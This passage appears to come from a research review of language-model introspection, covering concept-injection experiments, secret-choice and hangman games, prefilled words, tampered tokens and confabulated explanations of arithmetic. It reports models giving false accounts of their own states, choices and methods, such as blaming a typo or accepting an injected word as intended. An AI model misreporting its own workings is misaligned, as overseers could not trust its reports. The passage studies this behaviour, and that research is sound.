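These wrong answers are more plausibly misrepresentations than the untrained ones, because they come from a mechanism that was trained to report precision and does so reliably in familiar conditions. The disjunction problem makes even this uncertain, because the training examples all came from one compression method. They fit "my weights have 8 bits" and "my activations have the trace that this method leaves at 8 bits" equally well. If the internal signal means the second, it correctly indicates that the trace is absent, and the error is in the label "16-bit".

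The second reading has more support. Training on two methods instead of one didn't produce a readout that worked on other methods. After training, both compressed and uncompressed models more often reported that someone had modified them. Izawa and colleagues conclude that the readout matches particular traces to labels and doesn't detect quantization in general.

### Changes during a single run

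Quantization is permanent, so a compressed model may have no normal state to compare with its present one. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, temporarily altered activations in eight models and asked each model whether its computation had changed. In sham runs, Ferrara asked the same question without altering anything. A model that always says yes will seem to detect every change, but it will also say yes in every sham run, so detection has to be measured by the difference in the rate of yes answers between altered and sham runs.

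There was essentially no difference. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the discrimination score was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance, and a statistical test put any real advantage over chance below 0.0015. The information was again present inside the models, where probes detected the changes with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one model and 75.0 per cent in another. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that Ferrara had trained to report such changes classified 100 altered runs and 100 sham runs without a mistake, although the particular changes were new to it.

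The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, so it was wrong in either every altered run or every sham run. But its stated confidence in that answer was lower in altered runs, and separated them from sham runs with a score of 0.647.

Ferrara takes this as a sign that information about the change reaches the model's confidence without reaching its answer. Whether this makes the confidence more accurate depends on the fixed answer. A model that always said "no" was right to be less sure when something had changed, but a model that always said "yes" was less sure in exactly the runs where it was right. The statistical dependence is equally strong in both cases. The alteration might also lower the model's confidence in any answer. To check, researchers could ask the altered model how sure it is that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

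Ferrara distinguishes two ways in which a change could affect a report. In "first-order leakage", the altered activations push the model towards certain words, just as they might push it towards a wrong sum. In "second-order access", one part of the computation reads the state of another, and the report represents the change. Ferrara proposes to estimate the share of leakage by making the changes weaker and weaker:

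leakage share = 1 − (detection when the change has no effect on output / average detection)

Here detection means how much more often the model reports a change in altered runs than in sham runs. Suppose the difference averages 20 percentage points, but is only 5 points for changes too weak to affect the next-token probabilities. Leakage would then account for the other 15 points, or 75 per cent of the detection. The models' yes-or-no answers showed no detection to divide in this way, but the same method could show whether the drop in Qwen's confidence persists when the change is very slight.

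### A secret that nobody chose

Unlike compressed weights and altered activations, the state that Shkolnikov (2026) asked models about in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* had never existed. Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options, with an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". A program then wrote "DONE" into the transcript on the model's behalf. When a later prompt asked which option the model had chosen, the answers ranged over all ten.

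The runs contained no separate choices, because a model with fixed weights has activations that depend only on the transcript, and the transcript was the same in every run. If one run ends with "3" and another with "7", the difference arose when the program sampled the answer. In principle, the model could have settled on the same option in every run, say 7, but then its answers should have agreed.

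The models did much better when they had a choice to report. When the prompt included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they assigned that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability. In another condition, Shkolnikov chose an option by sampling and put it into the transcript, and the model's later preference matched it about 99 per cent of the time. The models also gave reasons for these sampled choices, but the reasons could not have caused them. When the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason, they gave the supplied reason.

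In an earlier experiment, Luo and colleagues found that a model's answers about its secret changed during a game, and they interpreted this as a change in its beliefs. Shkolnikov found similar drift when there was no choice and almost none when the prompt contained one, which affects how we should interpret the earlier result.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models in another way. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate runs whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model has one number in mind and answers honestly, the probabilities of "yes" should satisfy

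P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + ... + P(yes to 10) = 1

A model that has chosen a number must have a sum of one. For 11 of the models the sum was below 0.05, so they almost always denied having thought of any given number. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, which looks like a genuine choice, but its sum was 2.18 with only three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty. A model can therefore reach a sum of about one without having made a choice.

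Their second experiment is less convincing. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about its size, weight and other properties. The model avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5 per cent of games, and they attribute this to the lack of a fixed object. But when they told the model at every step what the object was, it still succeeded in only 21 per cent of games, so a missing object alone can't explain most of the failures.

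*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model whose replies depend only on the visible conversation can't hold a secret word that could differ between games with the same transcript. Suppose the player knows that the word has six letters and starts with "p", and now guesses "n". The right reply is yes if the secret is "planet" and no if it is "palace". The conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the model gives each reply the same probability in both, and those probabilities can't be right for both words. The proof still allows for a model that plays every game with "planet".

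Baldelli and colleagues gave models private notes that last from one turn to the next, which made their answers about the secret consistent. A statement about the secret could then describe the notes correctly or incorrectly. They also point out that chat services usually discard a model's hidden reasoning between turns. If a model chooses "planet" in reasoning that is then discarded, and later says the word was "palace", it is wrong about a choice it did make, but nothing connects the later statement to that choice.

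When Shkolnikov's models said "I chose 7" without having made a choice, they had no higher-order state about a choice either. Just before they answered, they were in a state that could lead to "3" as well as to "7", and nothing in them had the content "I chose 7" until sampling produced those words. The report resembles one produced by a targetless higher-order thought, but such a thought already has a definite content before it is reported and lacks only the state it describes.

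The finished sentence is still false, and it comes from a model that answers correctly when a choice is recorded. That is better than the compressed models did. But the choice the models can report is a line in their transcript, so the mistake seems closer to misreporting what happened in a game than to misperceiving an internal state.

### Words that the model didn't choose

In Cetoli (2026), *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, whenever a model wrote "the" in its answer to a simple question, a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Each of 19 models answered 100 questions with 101 different substitutes.

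Cetoli measured the effect inside the models using surprisal, the same quantity as pretraining loss, in natural logarithms. For every model, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap was higher than in an untouched answer, by 0.06 to 0.54. This means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities was 6 to 42 per cent lower.

A panel of three language models judged the replies. Depending on the model, between 1 and 46 per cent of replies noted that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1 per cent overall said that one word had replaced another. Models that tried to explain the odd word usually gave an innocent explanation. Gemma 3 27B said it had been trying to be playful, Qwen2.5-72B apologised for a mistake it hadn't made, and Qwen2.5-14B blamed a typo in the user's question.

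Cetoli describes the rise in surprisal as every model registering the swap, but the evidence is weaker than that, because a stray "scarf" makes a sentence harder to continue no matter who put it there. A better test would compare this rise with the one after odd words the model chose itself. If the two are equal, the rise isn't specific to tampering.

Gemma's explanation is a stronger candidate for misrepresentation than a made-up secret number, because it had a real state to get wrong. Its activations had led it to write "the", and later positions can draw on those activations through attention. Even so, anyone who saw only the altered reply might also guess that the writer was joking. One of Ferrara's controls would help here. It gives the visible text to a separate copy of the model and asks that copy the same questions. If the copy suggests a joke as often as Gemma claims to have made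 one, we have no reason to think that Gemma's explanation draws on anything private. (Models can also accept as intended a whole answer that someone else wrote for them.)

### How a model says it adds

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which researchers could compare a model's explanation with the process behind its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum while the other works out its last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1.

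This explanation is mostly false as an account of what happened inside the model, although Claude does use the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. It would be a good explanation if the user only wanted to know why the answer is 95. The process itself is also somewhat uncertain, because Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. If so, its explanation would be the same whichever method its circuits used. Other models seem to use other methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three medium-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a procedure like moving the hands of a clock. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025)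 reports separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, which is closer to the method taught in school.

If all these models gave the schoolbook explanation, it would be closer to the truth for some than for others, but only by coincidence, just as a "Tank full" sticker is true of any car that happens to have a full tank. The mismatch in Claude is therefore good evidence that its explanation doesn't come from the process it is meant to describe, but poor evidence that Claude has an incorrect internal representation of its own adding.

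Researchers would learn more by changing the process. They could interfere with the path for the last digit so that Claude answers 96, then ask for an explanation. If Claude replied that 6 and 9 make 16, its report would have changed along with its circuits, but Claude might only have adjusted the explanation to fit its answer. It would be more informative to change the method and leave the answer at 95.

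### Reports with a connection to lose

In these experiments, only the specially trained models gave reports that reliably followed one of their own states, so only they resemble the patient before the injury. The trained quantization readout comes closest to misrepresentation because it worked before it went wrong, although what it represents is uncertain. The untrained models made false statements about their precision, choices and methods, but the experiments don't show that any internal signal misrepresented its object.

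The experiment by Plunkett and colleagues is more promising, because the trained models' reports roughly followed the weights behind their choices. Singh and colleagues recount that the original models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't just repeating common sense about what people want in a flat. The trained models also gave their reports in separate conversations, so they couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices.

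These reports generally follow the weights, so we have a reason to call some of them errors. If a model says it weighs rent twice as heavily as its choices show, it has probably misjudged its own preferences. But if a researcher stops rent from influencing one choice, an unchanged report could still be true, because the model would normally weigh rent as it said.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing such reports by checking whether the computations behind a decision and a self-report have the same structure. The test doesn't require anyone to interpret the report. Claude's explanation of addition would probably fail it if Claude learned to add and to explain separately. But shared structure can show only that a report and a decision are connected, and a report could be about a decision without sharing its structure. In Fleming and Daw's second-order model,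 for instance, judgments about a decision rely on partly separate evidence.

A model could also report its preferences accurately from stored self-knowledge, without using the mechanism that makes its decisions. If Plunkett's models only learned a fact about their preferences, researchers could try to change the preferences through further training without updating that fact. A model might then still report that it cares most about rent after it has started choosing flats by size. Like the report of a patient with Anton's syndrome, this report would once have been true for a reason, but the state it describes would have changed.

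## When a report responds to an implanted state, what do its mistakes show?

Some language models can report changes to their activations without being trained to. The best-known evidence comes from concept injection, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used to test a range of Claude models. Unlike the compressed models' answers about their own precision, these reports change when a researcher implants a state. They could still be about something other than that state, such as a strange piece of text.

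Lindsey made a vector for "bread" by recording a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for the same request about other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added the vector to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the reply.

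A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed a detection *before* mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that has already written an irrelevant word can infer from its own text that something is wrong. In one reply, the model first denied any injection, then wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, broke off, and changed its answer to yes.

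Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and at a suitable strength. The publicly released models never claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 20 per cent rate is weak evidence of what later models can do.

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective awareness if it meets four criteria:

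1. **Accuracy:** the description is correct.
2. **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the thing it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
3. **Internality:** the influence stays inside the model and doesn't pass through text that the model has already written.
4. **Metacognitive representation:** the description comes from an internal representation of the state, such as "a thought about love", and not just from an impulse to write "love".

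Concept injection tests the first three fairly directly, but Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth. An impulse to write "bread" can't by itself produce the word "yes", so something inside the model must convert the presence of the impulse into an answer. It is hard to tell what that intermediate signal is about.

The first criterion excludes every false report, even those that are about the model's state but describe it incorrectly. That is reasonable in a definition of successful introspection, but the trials that Lindsey counts as failures may therefore include the most useful evidence about content.

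### Claiming a word that someone else wrote

Users of some models can write the beginning of a reply themselves, which is known as prefilling. Lindsey used it to set up a case where a model could be wrong about its own earlier state. The model read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Opus 4.1 usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

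Lindsey then reran the same conversation, but injected the vector for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 now accepted the word as intended much more often, and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated word had less effect. Injecting "bread" after the prefilled word, while the model was reading the question about it, did not produce the change.

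The true reply is weak evidence that the model consults its earlier states. Nothing in the sentence suggests bread, so anyone could guess from the transcript that the word was a mistake, and a model that labeled every out-of-place word a mistake would be right every time. The false reply is much better evidence. The transcript is identical with and without the injection, so a process that used only the text would have given the same answer both times. The answer changed, so it must have depended on the earlier activations.

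It is less clear what the model got wrong. The vector comes from a moment when the model was about to talk about bread, so injecting it may create something close to a plan to say "bread". In that case the model was right about its earlier state and wrong only about where the word came from. People make similar mistakes. Someone about to push a door as it opens automatically may think they opened it, but they are right that they intended to.

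Alternatively, the model may never consider its intentions. The injection may change what the model associates with the sentence, so that "bread" seems to follow from it naturally. A later check would then find that the word fits, and the model's mistake would be about the words in the conversation. Lindsey points out that there is a spectrum between working out afresh what one would have said and consulting a stored prediction, and the experiment doesn't show where the model falls on it. The injection worked best in a layer slightly over halfway through the network, earlier than the best layer for detecting injected thoughts. The two abilities therefore probably rely on different mechanisms, and an answer about the content of one may not apply to the other.

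### Three things a "yes" could mean

When a model reports an injected thought about bread, the signal behind the "yes" could mean that the concept of bread is present, that something is unusual, or that someone has altered the model's activations. Lindsey's main experiment can't distinguish between these, because all three are true after an injection and false without one. The last two rows of the table do distinguish between them.

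| What the researchers do | "Bread is present" | "Something is unusual" | "My activations were altered" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | False | False | False |
| Inject "bread" | True | True | True |
| Inject "oceans" | False | True | True |
| Write a prompt that makes the model dwell on bread | True | True | False |

If the signal comes on in a few cases when one of these contents would be false, those cases could well be errors. But if they are as common as the cases when the content would be true, that content is a poor candidate for what the signal represents.

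Sometimes "yes" has none of these meanings, because the injection simply pushes the model towards that answer. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much this raised the model's score for "yes" relative to "no". With a strong injection in the first layer, the score rose by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

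Lindsey had checked for this and found that injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions more often. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post about similar experiments on 14 open models, objects that counting answers can hide a bias toward "yes". When asked whether the earth is flat, a model starts with such a strong preference for "no" that its score for "yes" could rise a lot without changing its answer. This is a fair objection to Lindsey's control, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.1 had such a bias.

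A general push towards "yes" also can't explain how well Llama 3.1 8B located an injected concept. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, the model was right up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance.

### Right about the injection, wrong about the concept

The forum post also describes a direct test of whether "yes" means that a particular concept is present. The prompt asked about one concept, such as oceans, while the injected vector was either for that concept or for a very different one, such as masquerades. In none of the 14 models did a match produce a significantly larger shift towards "yes". (The question itself mentions oceans, so the concept is present to some extent in every condition, which may weaken the contrast.)

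In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and let the models name the concept themselves. Neither model claimed a detection in a few dozen runs without an injection. With injections in the best layer, Qwen claimed a detection in 53.9 per cent of usable replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. For Llama, the figures were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent.

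When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, the concept was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake, at 21.3 per cent. Both models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models were reading the injected concept badly, we would expect near misses instead, such as "cake" for "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On their account, a model names the right concept only because steering makes it more likely to talk about that concept. Further experiments support this. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen named the right concept far less often. When they wrote the concept into the model's earlier reply as a hint, correct naming improved more than detection.

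So if a model answers "yes, apple" after an injection of "bread", the "yes" may reflect a working detector while "apple" is a default. "Apple" is a false description of the injected thought, but, like the "Tank full" sticker, it is probably not a misreading, because almost any other injected concept would have produced the same answer.

Even Qwen's "yes" answers need caution, because at many layers it was as ready to report an injection in another model as in itself. At one of the more promising settings, it claimed in 29 per cent of replies to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rate at such settings was higher than both of these rates, so Lederman and Mahowald think that a real effect remains after allowing for this bias towards "yes".

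Not every model is so poor at naming concepts. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested six models that take images as well as text. With a blank grey image, Gemma 3 27B detected the injection and gave the exact concept in 31.3 per cent of trials when asked about its thoughts. Under the same injection, it gave the concept in only 3.3 per cent of trials when asked for the first word that came to mind. If steering alone were responsible, Gemma should have given the concept about as often in both cases. The comparison isn't perfect, because the word a model gives by default depends heavily on how the question is phrased, as Lederman and Mahowald found with "apple", but it is still good evidence that steering alone doesn't explain Gemma's answers about its thoughts. None of the other models showed this advantage.

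### When a prompt passes for an injection

If the signal means "my activations were altered", it should stay off when an unusual state comes from the prompt alone. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding a third kind of run, called "gaslight". In these runs they didn't alter the activations but told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

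In the first test, the models could choose only between Lindsey's two options, an injected thought or no injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B behaved much as Claude had, with very few false alarms and a fair number of correct detections. But they also labelled many of the gaslight runs as injections. The test was slightly unfair, because a model that registered something odd in the prompt had no accurate way to report it.

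The researchers then added a third answer option, manipulation through the text. Llama's accuracy was close to chance, and it chose the injection option disproportionately often. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also did fairly well with two options and failed with three. In these models, the signal can hardly mean "my activations were altered". Singh and colleagues think training could probably teach models to make the distinction.

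A system can fail to identify the source of a state and still represent the state itself, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. People sometimes can't remember whether they locked the front door or only imagined doing it, even though they may picture the scene accurately. Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to tell what one perceived from what one's mind produced.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested this ability by asking each model what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was. Gemma reported the injected concept as a visible object in 22.7 per cent of trials with a blank image, and in 51 per cent when they doubled the strength of the injection. Injecting a concept at the positions that encode the image could make the model describe pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

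Gemma also made the opposite mistake. With a different wording of the prompt, it reported an injected thought for 93 per cent of images, although the researchers had injected nothing. The thoughts it named were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog.

Both kinds of mistake make sense if the signal means that a certain concept is present. A picture of a dog may well activate the concept of loyalty, so the report would be right about the concept and wrong only about its source. Qwen's apples, by contrast, suggested a signal with no particular concept in it. A "yes" may therefore come from different signals in different models, or even in one model with different prompts.

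### A detection that the answer denies

Most injections don't lead to a claim of detection, and a denial can be false too. When Lindsey injected "ocean", one reply denied any injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had clearly affected the text, but not the answer to the question.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for signs that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B detected injected concepts despite such denials. They injected a concept vector while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking about the injection. The wording of that part was fixed, so only the model's stored activations could carry information about the injection. By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

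To see what happened before the final answer, they used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. From about layer 48 of 64, "yes" became much more probable with an injection than without one, but the difference shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in their two models. In trials where the answer was "no", the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. Injections lowered these odds for ordinary questions with the answer "no", so they didn't make "yes" more likely in general.

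If the intermediate signal is about the injection, it is correct, and the error arises between the signal and the answer. The denial is then what Baker and colleagues call misuse. But a high intermediate probability for the word "yes" isn't enough to show that the model has detected anything. It might be only a bias towards the word, and to establish what it is about, we would need the same kinds of evidence as for a spoken "yes".

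The denials may arise partly because training teaches chatbots to disclaim having thoughts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that leads it to refuse requests. The model's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

Background information can have a similar effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave their model a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states and including the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability of "yes" after an injection to 39.9 per cent, while the probability in runs without an injection was only 0.8 per cent. They also misdescribed the intervention, telling the model that they had fine-tuned its weights. With the same document, average accuracy over runs with and without an injection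 was 70 per cent under the correct description and 84 per cent under the wrong one. A signal that meant "my activations were altered" should have led the model to deny that anyone had changed its weights.

The stored activations contained information about the injected concept. When the model chose from a list of nine concepts, its choice carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which one the researchers had injected, although it never identified cats or bread. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that this might show only that the injected state persists, and they don't claim that the model represents it as one of its own states.

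Sometimes a model denies having an implanted state without having detected it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers implanted a state associated with pain. It changed the model's behaviour, and they could still decode it at the point where the answer formed. But only one of their methods produced more reports of the state than matched controls did, by 2.2 percentage points. Training could teach a model to name the state without error, so the information was available, but the untrained model seems to have had no connection between the state and its reports.

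### Moving the reported position

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models whether a concept had been injected and, if so, where. Each prompt listed ten labeled words. The researchers injected a concept at one of the words or did nothing, and the model had to reply with a label or "none". They took the answer from the scores for the first token of the reply, so the model couldn't use its own text as a clue.

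The three models did much better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. But the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts from the whole English vocabulary that worked best for each model, so the accuracy isn't typical of concepts in general.

They then searched the middle layers for attention heads that control whether the model reports a position at all, and selected sets of 32, which they call gate heads. They switched the gate on by copying the outputs of these heads from a run with an injection into a run without one, and switched it off by doing the reverse.

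| Model | Right position after an injection | Any position with nothing injected | The same, gate switched on | "None" after an injection | The same, gate switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 37.7% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 37.2% | 69.3% | 25.3% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 12.2% | 62.6% | 23.8% | 80.7% |

One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, help select which position the model reports. When Zou and colleagues forced these heads to attend to a candidate position other than the one with the injection, Qwen named the new position 63 per cent of the time and Llama 70 per cent. The effect was weaker in Gemma, which named the new position 36 per cent of the time and the original position 28 per cent.

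Researchers can therefore produce two sorts of false report on demand. Redirecting the router heads makes a model misplace an injection that did occur. Switching on the gate makes it report the position of an injection that never occurred, much like a targetless higher-order state. (Copying the heads' outputs is itself a change to the model's activations, so a signal that meant only "my activations were altered" would be true by accident. The position would still be wrong.)

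The two parts of the report can also go wrong separately. When the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router's position in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate's in 3 to 5 per cent. The same gate signal can combine with any of ten positions. This gives the report some of the structure that a single on-or-off activation lacks, and makes it easier to say what would count as an error. But a model could use the same arrangement to find a misspelt word in a list, so the parts might combine to mean "there is something odd about word seven".

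Zou and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest version of that reading. When they injected nothing and instead replaced one of the ten words with the word for a concept, the models located the out-of-place word only 1 to 11 per cent of the time.

Zou and colleagues also injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors. The models reported positions no more often than they did with nothing injected. They infer that the mechanism isn't a general anomaly detector, since the random vectors changed the activations by just as much as the concept vectors did. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 did detect random vectors, but only when they were much stronger than usual, and then in just 9 of 100 trials. If the signal means "my activations were altered", it misses almost every alteration that doesn't resemble a concept.

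Macar and colleagues found a different mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, and they use the word "gate" in nearly the opposite sense. Their gate features promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. The model also has a very large number of "evidence carriers", features that each respond to changes in particular directions. An injection activates some of these, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the gates to their values from runs without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one made the model falsely report an injection in up to 25.1 per cent of trials.

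No single attention head made a noticeable difference in the experiments by Macar and colleagues, whereas 32 heads together had a large effect in those by Zou and colleagues. This may be because the tasks differed. Zou's models needed attention to carry information from one of ten words to the place where the answer forms. Macar and colleagues followed Lindsey's method, in which the injection reaches that place directly.

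Both mechanisms fit the idea that detecting an injection is separate from identifying it. After Macar and colleagues restored the gates, they made the model name a concept anyway, and it was right 46.2 per cent of the time, compared with 57.7 per cent before. The most important gate became less active both when the researchers added more of a concept vector and when they subtracted more of it. We would expect this from a measure of how normal things are, but it would be unlikely in a feature that stood for one concept.

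### Is noticing an anomaly already introspection?

Zou and colleagues argue that detecting anomalies can count as introspection. On Lindsey's criteria, a model that detects a change inside itself is introspecting if its report depends on the change, the influence is internal, and the report isn't a direct translation of the change into words. They think the gate heads show that the last condition holds. With the gate switched off, the models usually answered "none" even when the router heads still carried the position, so information about the change did not automatically lead to a report.

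This is a good answer to the complaint that detecting anomalies is too simple to count as introspection, but it concerns the route from the change to the report. The signal could still be about something outside the model. Someone with tinnitus may hear ringing and think that a phone is ringing in the next room. The ringing comes from their own auditory system and nobody else can hear it, but their thought is about a phone, and it is false. If a researcher had told them that an implant in their ear would ring on half of the trials, the same experience could lead them to report, correctly, that the implant was ringing.

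An injection could similarly set off a signal that something in the text is odd. The model has just read about injected thoughts in the prompt, so it could attribute the oddity to one. It would then correctly report an injected thought on the basis of a false signal about the text.

Another of Lindsey's experiments gives some evidence against this explanation. Lindsey injected a concept while the model was reading an unrelated sentence, then asked it in separate runs to name the word it was thinking about and to copy out the sentence. Opus 4.1 could often do both, and every model did better than chance. The injection evidently doesn't have to make a model misread the text, though Gemma's reports of objects that weren't in the picture show that this confusion can happen.

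The mistakes may fit better if the signal means something narrower than "something is unusual", namely that a concept is active that the context doesn't call for. This would explain why random vectors mostly go undetected, why a prompt about an obsession can trigger a report of an injection, and why a model may be unable to identify the concept responsible. It fits less well with Lindsey's finding that subtracting a concept vector could work about as well as adding one. Researchers could test this reading by injecting "bread" into a conversation about baking. The signal should appear as often as it does in other conversations if it means that the activations have been altered, but it should mostly be absent if it means that a concept is out of place.
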